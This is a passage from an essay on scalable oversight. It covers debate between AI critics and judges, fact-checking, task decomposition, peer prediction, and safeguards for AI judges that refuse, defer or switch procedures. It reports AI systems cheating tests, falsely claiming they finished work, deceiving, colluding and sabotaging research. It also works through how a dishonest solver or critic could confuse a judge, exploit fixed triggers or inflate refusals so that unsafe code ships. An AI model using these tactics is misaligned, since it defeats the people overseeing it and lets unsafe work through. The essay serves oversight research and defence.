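| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two unsuccessful pairs, where the critic had no advantage over the judge, the judge also checked less when it had a critic. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The gpt-oss judge then drew up a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Another AI worked out the rates of checking from the transcripts and no human verified them, but a fall from 82% to 31% is unlikely to be an artefact.

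A single critique gave most of the benefit. In the successful pairs, the judge's verdict after the critic's first statement matched its verdict after the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after that statement cut the cost of the run from about $58 to $21. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own answer, did not help reliably: it made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

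The gain also depended on how well the judge performed alone. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair a judge as capable as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3. Both changes raised the consultancy scores and left the debate scores at about 84%. So part of the original gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy, and 7.3 points is the safer estimate for that pair.

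These results led the researchers to propose a check before deployment. The developer takes a small set of cases from the intended use, with known answers, and measures how well the judge and the critic each classify the answers on their own. The developer also records whether the judge tests the critic's claims or just repeats them. If the critic is not clearly better than the judge, or the judge doesn't test its claims, the developer does not use debate.

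The number of known answers the developer needs depends on the size of the critic's lead over the judge in accuracy. If the two disagree on a quarter of cases, the developer needs about 80 known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 15 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a lead of three points takes about 2,200, though a lead that small is hardly worth the expense.

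### Objections to the comparison with consultancy

When the team posted the results online, another debate researcher objected to both the baseline and the metric, and thought the procedure was more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate. Neither the critic nor the consultant had to defend an answer it thought was false. This setup may be closer to ordinary use, but it leaves out the hostile parties that scalable oversight is meant to handle. The team accepted that its version was collaborative and said it wanted to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules.

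The objection to the metric was that macro-F1 is higher for judges with balanced verdicts, even if those verdicts are random. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, so it could look worse than debate for this reason alone. The team calculated that the effect explains about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, rose by 14.3 points, and plain accuracy rose by 7.6.

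That reply largely settles the question about the metric. The objection to the baseline still stands, because an honest critic that is allowed to agree is much easier to use than one rewarded for winning. Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

The team later added mathematics problems, and the results suggest that a judge may do better to switch to seeing only the solver's answer when the parties' arguments don't help it. For the two weaker pairs, the judge scored higher with the answer alone than when the solver also argued for it (0.750 against 0.682 for gpt-oss). Adding a critic didn't beat the answer alone either.

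### Giving the judge a few facts to check

Adding a small amount of new evidence to a debate can do harm. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. Both had a page-long description of the relevant continent, which the judge had not read. The judge could pick factual claims from the debate and ask another model, which had the description, whether the text supported them. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

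The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, based on 318 debates in each column.

| Judge | No queries | One query | Two queries | Five queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The experimenter looked at debates that the judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new errors. One was that the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and received a "no". For example, it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said that the penalty was paid but didn't mention disputes, so the reply should have been "not addressed". Such replies accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

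In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and took this as support for the whole argument. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this type.

A better fact-checker should prevent many of the false denials. Irrelevant confirmations are harder to prevent, because a dishonest party can fill its speech with true details for the judge to confirm. To recognize them, the judge needs to work out what would follow if the claim were false, and a weak judge may not be able to do that.

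With 20 queries, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. This is encouraging, but a judge with a true error rate of 7% would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same. The models are also old, and the low error rate without queries suggests that the false answers were easy to reject. Web search helped the judges described earlier much more, probably because it gave them passages of text instead of one-word replies.

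### Asking a smaller question

A judge that can't assess a whole argument may be able to assess part of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that this helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Some parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. For instance, someone deciding whether an AI is scheming has to decide how much weight to give a particular experiment as evidence, and a mistake there can undermine the whole conclusion.

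Splitting a task can also leave out the question that needs answering. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI divided tasks into parts and gave some of them to people. This procedure got every item about deception wrong, across three datasets. The parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. For some logic puzzles, the AI translated each statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle. The researchers suggest having a classifier identify the type of task first, so the AI can be given suitable instructions for splitting it. They would also require the split to include the step that decides the answer.

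*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and cases of deception. An AI split the task, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to a person. The accuracy of three-person panels rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on items that the AI got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. The comparison is observational, but it points to a serious problem for oversight, because human input is most useful where the AI is wrong.

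Another way to narrow the question is to have the judge evaluate a critique of the answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as judging an answer can be easier than producing it. In the code example, the judge would decide whether the critic's objection was sound, and in a further round could decide whether a reply to that objection was sound. The paper reports supporting evidence from experiments with human and AI evaluators. An obfuscated argument would still be a problem, since the critic would have no specific objection to offer.

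### Oversight without a verdict

An overseer that can't decide whether an answer is right may still notice that something is missing. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The weak critic could point out, for example, that the answer ignored a boundary case, without having to solve the problem or say whether the answer was correct.

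| Task | Strong model | Weak critic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard science questions | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics gain is two more problems out of 60. The gain in following instructions is much larger, but some of it may come from having a second try, because Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising without a critique. When they reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the strong model still followed instructions more often than with no critique. On the science questions, misleading critiques removed the benefit. At least one of 16 attempts was right on 83.3% of questions with misleading critiques, compared with 90.4% with ordinary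 critiques and 83.8% with none.

The researchers also trained strong models to answer as if they had received the weak critic's advice. Accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. For training, the researchers kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. This selection requires known answers, so the method still needs a reliable judge during training.

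Feedback is a sensible option for an outmatched judge when the strong model is trying to do well. Somebody still has to decide whether to ship the revised code, either by giving a verdict or by applying the default. A dishonest solver can also fix the faults the critic mentions and leave the most important one in place.

Peer prediction dispenses with the judge's opinion of the answer altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a weak model, called the expert, predict one AI's answer before and after reading another AI's answer to the same question. If *S* is the answer it reads and *T* the answer it has to predict, the author of *S* earns

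log P(*T* | *S*) − log P(*T*).

If reading *S* raises the expert's probability of *T* from 10% to 40%, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer helps predict what others will say, including the mistakes of models that know less.

After training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, the researchers restored most of its lost accuracy using these rewards and an expert with only 135 million parameters. In a separate test, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over a hundredfold. This is one of the few results in which oversight gets easier as the gap widens.

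However, the models were told to deceive and had not been trained to beat the score. The theorems behind the method show that no single model gains by lying if the others are honest. They don't cover models that collude, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an open problem. Several copies of one model telling the same false story could predict one another very well. The scores also only rank answers or models against each other. That can be enough for training, but a company can't tell from a ranking whether a particular code change is safe.

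### Choosing a procedure

The table summarizes these findings. The evidence ratings are a matter of judgement, and none of the evidence covers parties that had trained for a long time against the procedure in question.

| Condition | Suitable procedure | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic classifies answers better than the judge, and the judge checks its claims | One critique, then a verdict | Moderate: three successful pairs of models, without training |
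| The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge only repeats its claims | The judge assesses the answer alone | Limited: a few weaker pairs |
| The judge is very weak, and the parties are honest and well calibrated | Cooperative discussion | Limited: clear average gain, but one pair of consultants for the effect of judge strength |
| The judge lacks facts that a text can settle | The relevant passages, not a handful of yes-or-no checks | Moderate for supplying text; one small experiment on the harm from a few checks |
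| Each part is easier to judge than the whole, and the parts include the deciding step | A smaller question | Weak: sound in principle, mixed results in practice |
| The judge can spot omissions but can't decide, and the solver is cooperative | Feedback and revision, with the default still in force | Limited: small models and no test of revision alone |
| Several models answer the same question and don't collude | Peer prediction, for training | Limited: one study with old models |

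Choosing the best procedure case by case is probably unrealistic. Shi and colleagues tested rules for a related choice, whether to use the human panel's answer or the AI's. A perfect rule would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for one of the AI models alone. The rules they tested relied on signals such as each side's confidence. Even when the researchers picked the rule that did best on the test, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and answer source. A rule for choosing procedures needs the same kind of signal, so for now it seems better for developers to choose one procedure for a whole class of cases they have measured.

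### Fixed rules and the judge's discretion

A developer can choose the procedure for each class of case in advance, or let the judge switch when it sees fit. Switching at its own discretion lets the judge respond to things nobody foresaw. If a debate about timing turns out to depend on which version of a library the servers run, the judge can look it up instead of hearing three more rounds.

But a party can steer a judge that has this discretion. Suppose a solver with a wrong answer wins 20% of debates, and 50% of cases in which the judge gives up on the debate and questions the solver alone. If the solver can confuse the judge into switching 60% of the time, and its chance in the remaining debates stays the same, it wins

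0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 38%

of cases. A rule that always uses debate for timing disputes closes this route, although a confused judge may still give the wrong verdict in the debate.

A party that controls what triggers a rule can exploit it, even if the rule was written down in advance. For example, a rule to drop the critic after 40 disputed steps gives the solver an incentive to dispute 40 steps. The pre-deployment check by Elasky and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends on the models and the type of task, which are both settled before anyone argues. A classifier that sorts tasks by type is also fairly safe, as long as the party under review doesn't write the task description that the classifier uses.

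Some attempts to steer the judge are harmless. A critic with a valid objection has good reason to ask for a load test, because the test would confirm the objection. The side that is right benefits when a switch makes the judge more accurate, and the other side benefits when it makes the judge less accurate. The judge could therefore have more freedom to add relevant evidence than to dismiss an opponent or tell the parties to agree among themselves.

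Even then, it matters who picks the evidence. The judges in the fictional-worlds experiment chose their own queries, and often chose claims that were irrelevant to the question. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, only passed checks count towards acceptance, so an eloquent explanation isn't enough by itself. For the code dispute, that would mean agreeing on the load tests, and on what result counts as a pass, before the coder and the critic begin to argue.

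## Safeguards for refusals, deferrals and switches

A developer that lets its judge refuse, defer or switch procedures needs safeguards beyond load tests agreed in advance, because someone could use any of these options to avoid an unwelcome verdict. That person could be the coder, the critic, a judge who wants less work, or someone at a company that wants to ship.

| Safeguard | Abuse it should prevent | Evidence |
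| --- | --- | --- |
| A default that withholds approval | Confusing the judge to get an action through | In use in Claude Code, for failed reviews |
| Triggers fixed before the case | Steering the case to a friendlier overseer or procedure | In use in Claude Code, for handing decisions to the user |
| Test cases with known answers | Winning through errors the judge doesn't notice | Tested on AI judges before deployment, and on human reviewers |
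| Random audits | The same, and hiding bad work among refused cases | Proposed; people did poorly at a similar task |
| Coverage alarms | Pushing more and more cases out of the judge's reach | Proposed |
| Recorded reasons | Refusing for convenience | Proposed |
| Protection from pressure | Getting approval by leaning on the judge | Proposed |

### Withholding approval

If unapproved changes don't ship, the coder has little to gain from confusing the judge in deployment, provided the block lasts. In the earlier example of a solver with an obfuscated argument, the judge accepted the argument 28% of the time, rejected it 12% of the time and was lost in the other 60%. If the solver may resubmit after every refusal and the hearings are independent, it eventually wins 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12), or 70%, of its cases. With a limit of three attempts, it still wins 55%. A refused change should therefore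 come back only with new evidence, such as a load test, not with a new argument.

Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter version for research papers written by an AI agent. A checking model debates each paper *n* times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent debates, it has a 0.03% chance of passing them all. However, a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate passes all five only 77% of the time. The 0.03% figure is too low, because the same checker conducts all five debates and may miss the same flaw in each.

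When inaction is dangerous, as when a self-driving car is heading for a wall, the developer needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI under review. For the car, a simple program that brakes might be enough. If no safe fallback exists, the developer probably shouldn't give the AI the job.

### Ten thousand code changes

Suppose the coder submits 10,000 changes. The judge decides 7,000 of them, with a certified error rate of at most 5%, and refuses the other 3,000. Engineers have time to review 500 of the refused changes, which they pick at random, leaving 2,500 unreviewed. Assume that 30% of the refused changes are unsafe and that the engineers make no mistakes. Assume also the worst case for the judge, in which 5% of its verdicts are wrong and every wrong verdict approves an unsafe change.

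If the company blocks the remaining 2,500 changes, 350 unsafe changes ship because of the judge's errors, and 1,750 safe changes wait. If it lets all 2,500 through, another 750 unsafe changes ship, for a total of 1,100. The judge's own accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a company that tracked only that figure would not notice that about three times as many unsafe changes were shipping.

The 30% figure is invented, but refused cases are probably worse than average because they tend to be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that AI systems misbehave more on harder tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

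Now suppose the parties push refusals up to half of all cases, while the engineers can still review only 500.

| Refusals | Unsafe changes shipped if the rest are blocked | Unsafe changes shipped if the rest go through | Safe changes held back by blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 350 | 1,100 | 1,750 |
| 5,000, with 30% unsafe | 250 | 1,600 | 3,150 |
| 5,000, where the extra 2,000 are all unsafe | 350 | 2,960 | 1,890 |

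The last row shows what a coder would aim for. The coder confuses the judge only about unsafe changes that the judge would otherwise have rejected, so 58% of the refused changes are now unsafe. The judge also makes its 350 errors in 5,000 verdicts instead of 7,000, which raises its error rate to 7%, so the certificate no longer holds.

If the company blocks unreviewed changes, the coder gains nothing by confusing the judge, because those 2,000 changes stay out anyway. But a critic rewarded for keeping changes out would gain from confusing the judge about safe ones. If the extra 2,000 refusals were all safe changes, the company would hold back 3,690 safe changes in total. No default removes the incentive for both the coder and the critic, so the developer also has to monitor how often the judge refuses and why.

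### Fixing the triggers in advance

Before the first case, the developer can write down what triggers a refusal, a deferral or a switch, and who receives the deferred cases. For example, Claude Code hands over to the user after three blocks in a row. When several engineers could take a deferred case, choosing one at random stops the parties from learning which engineer to write for.

To keep some flexibility, the developer could let the judge withhold approval for reasons that aren't among the listed triggers. The judge still couldn't approve a change through an unlisted procedure.

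### Test cases and audits

Calibration before release shows how good the judge was before the parties adapted to it. To check whether it is still that good, the developer can mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. Some would be real changes with a planted fault, which the developer must keep from shipping, and others would be changes already known to be safe. The safe ones are just as useful, because a critic that raises unfounded doubts will cause refusals on them. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command among the approval prompts was a test of this type, and the human reviewers missed most of the commands. Convincing faults take skilled people time to make, and a capable party may learn to recognise them.

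Random audits avoid the problem of recognition, since any real case may be audited. An expert examines the case again with more time and better tools. Suppose the company moves 100 of its 500 reviews to cases the judge has decided, and sounds an alarm if ten or more verdicts are wrong. At a true error rate of 5%, the alarm goes off by chance about 3% of the time. It would almost certainly catch the solver in the earlier example that raised the judge's error rate to 27.7% without lowering coverage. A rise to 10% would set it off only about 55% of the time. The audits also leave 100 fewer reviews for refused changes, so about 70 more safe changes are left waiting.

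The company also needs to audit a random sample of the refused cases. If 30 out of 100 audited cases turn out to be unsafe, the true share among all refused cases is probably between 21% and 40%, which is precise enough to tell the first row of the table from the last. If its engineers review only the most urgent refusals, the company can't reliably estimate this share, because those cases may not be typical.

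These safeguards depend on auditors noticing errors. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If auditors notice one error in three, they will measure an error rate of 27.7% as about 9%, and the alarm in the example will fail to go off more than half the time.

Some evidence supports this worry. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, used a benchmark that involves telling real research code from subtly sabotaged code, a task people had done poorly at. Debate gave an AI judge little or no advantage over working alone. A swarm of agents that each looked for one specific kind of sabotage did somewhat better, but the difference was within the noise. The work is still in progress, so it is too early to conclude that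 debate can't help. For now, audits look most dependable where an auditor can run the program instead of just reading it.

Auditing cases one at a time also misses errors in how a company combines its evidence. Suppose ten studies each support the safety of a system, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. An auditor who checks each study against its stated uncertainty may find nothing wrong.

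### Coverage alarms and recorded reasons

A jump in refusals is much easier to detect than a rise in errors, because counting refusals doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the normal refusal rate is 30%, an alarm set to go off at 44 refusals in a batch of 100 cases will go off by chance about once in 500 batches. If the rate jumps to 50%, the alarm has a 90% chance of going off in the first batch.

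The alarm should compare each batch's refusal rate with the rate measured at calibration, because parties could evade a comparison with the previous batch by raising the rate slowly. The developer should also count refusals separately for each type of case, since a coder may need to confuse the judge about only one type. A run of difficult but honest work will also trigger the alarm, and somebody will then have to spend time finding out that nothing is wrong. The alarm can't detect errors that leave the judge confident, so it doesn't replace audits.

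Recorded reasons make an alarm easier to interpret. The judge records where it got lost and what evidence would have settled the matter before it learns what anyone else decided. If most refusals cite a missing fact, a search tool may fix the problem. If most cite arguments too long to follow, the judge probably needs a different procedure or a stronger overseer. Vague reasons that cluster at the end of the working week may mean that the judge is tired or avoiding work.

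Writing reasons takes time, and an AI judge's stated reason may not be the real one. The developer also has to keep the reasons out of the parties' training, because the parties would learn from them how to confuse the judge.

### Pressure on the judge

Refusals delay work, so people who want a verdict will be tempted to press for one. They may ask for a lower confidence cut-off or reward the judge for the number of cases it decides. They may also be hopeful; in a forum comment about companies that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, Irving wrote that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

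One protection is to have someone who isn't responsible for shipping control the cut-off, and to allow changes only between batches. The judge's pay or reward shouldn't depend on coverage. Managers may need the power to override a refusal in an emergency, but the record should then show the change as unreviewed, or the figures will overstate the quality of the oversight. Limiting repeated challenges to AI judges would help, because they often abandon correct verdicts under pressure.

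A company can also quietly stop following its own rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external verification as evidence that it still follows them. Verification costs money and gives outsiders access to sensitive work, which companies may resist.

### What a developer would have to demonstrate

A developer also has to show that the system is safe with all these parts working together. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues sketches such an argument for an AI company's research agent. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. It would have to defend four claims:

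1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate below a limit ε during deployment.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Refusals mainly affect the last two claims. Suppose the company sets ε at 5%, the judge's certified error rate, but lets unreviewed changes through. Unsafe changes then result in 11% of all cases in the first row of the earlier table, and in 16% or 30% in the other rows. The fourth claim would therefore rely on an ε that is too low by a factor of two to six.

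The third claim depends on debate and retraining covering every answer and action in deployment. Dropping refused cases from training would leave the agent uncorrected on work the judge can't follow. Continued training is also risky because it may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage a project.

The fourth claim holds only in low-stakes settings, so the agent works offline and the company resets the datacentre. For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest training on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they expect this to repair the argument only partly.

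Several assumptions remain open:

- **Exploration.** A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater could hold back its best counterarguments in this way, for instance. One proposed check is to keep training one debater against a fixed opponent and see how far the opponent's reward falls. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.
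- **Obfuscated arguments.** The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which needs stable arguments. For questions without them, the protocol returns no answer. That is safe, but the system won't be much use if it happens often. The safety case leaves the evidence for stability blank.
- **Human judgement.** The judges' systematic errors must be small. A company could compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics, but good results there may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.
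- **Consistent meanings.** A prover might use a word in one sense in one part of its argument and in another sense elsewhere. A judge that sees only the final small claim would miss this.

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with existing techniques. Their sketch is still useful as a list of what a developer would need to prove.

### What to do about frequent refusals

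*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes two ways a safety programme can fail. The researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may wrongly believe they have found one. A judge that refuses keeps the company in the first situation, which is much better than the second, provided that someone acts on the refusals.

In the example, the company would need six times as many reviews to clear all 3,000 refusals, and ten times as many to clear 5,000. Adding this oversight capacity only makes sense if the reviewers are better than the judge on the refused cases, and in disputes about timing the engineers may be no better. Before hiring anyone, the company should check this on a small batch with known answers.

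Using the AI for fewer kinds of work often reduces the amount of review needed. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 changes involve timing, and these account for 2,400 of the 3,000 refusals. If the company stops using the AI for timing changes, 7,000 changes and 600 refusals remain. Its engineers can review 500 of those refusals, and the other 100 changes are held back by default. The company loses the AI's help with its hardest work, which may be what it most wanted, but oversight is now roughly adequate for the rest.

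The company shouldn't deploy the system if refusals occur across every kind of case and no available reviewer does better, because narrowing the system's use would not help. The same is true if the default is itself dangerous.

For mistakes that an AI makes unknowingly, Shah and colleagues recommend avoiding extreme stakes and releasing systems in stages. Both apply here. The company could begin with a small share of its work and expand only while reviewers keep up with the refusals and audits find no problems. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, so a refusal rate that rises from one model to the next is a sign that the following model may be harder still to supervise.

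A low refusal rate is not enough to justify deploying a system, because a judge that is outmatched by the system may rarely refuse and still be confidently wrong. A company that treats a low rate as permission to deploy also gives itself a reason to lower the confidence cut-off below which the judge refuses.

### Irving and Yudkowsky on far stronger systems

Researchers dispute whether any arrangement of this kind could work for systems far beyond human ability. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about human extinction from AI, discussed the question for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them,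 and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's claim concerns institutions as well as methods, and either can fail without the other. A sound debate protocol does little good if a company overrides its judge whenever a deadline approaches. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives his wider position. It predicts that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding or methods would lead to human extinction, and calls for an aggressive policy response. If that is right, safeguards for a weak judge do not justify deploying such a system.

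In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, Irving said he thinks the leading companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He said that no current oversight method provably works at scale in simple mathematical models of superintelligence, and that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution.

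Irving also doubts that good behaviour will carry over to much stronger systems. He recalled Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without racism, then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. Today's models are far better, but Irving pointed out that they can't sustain an adversarial argument for more than a few turns, while people can argue for hours. Experiments with them therefore reveal little about debates between superintelligent systems. He said separately that most oversight experiments since the original report on obfuscated arguments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

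Irving rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism, but not because he thinks existing oversight is good enough. He co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, to look for better methods through theory and small experiments, which would make little sense if the problem could not be solved. When Reed asked him when AI development should slow down, Irving answered "Now", though he thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone. If a company's judge can't follow a far stronger system, both Irving's and Yudkowsky's positions are reasons not to deploy that system yet.
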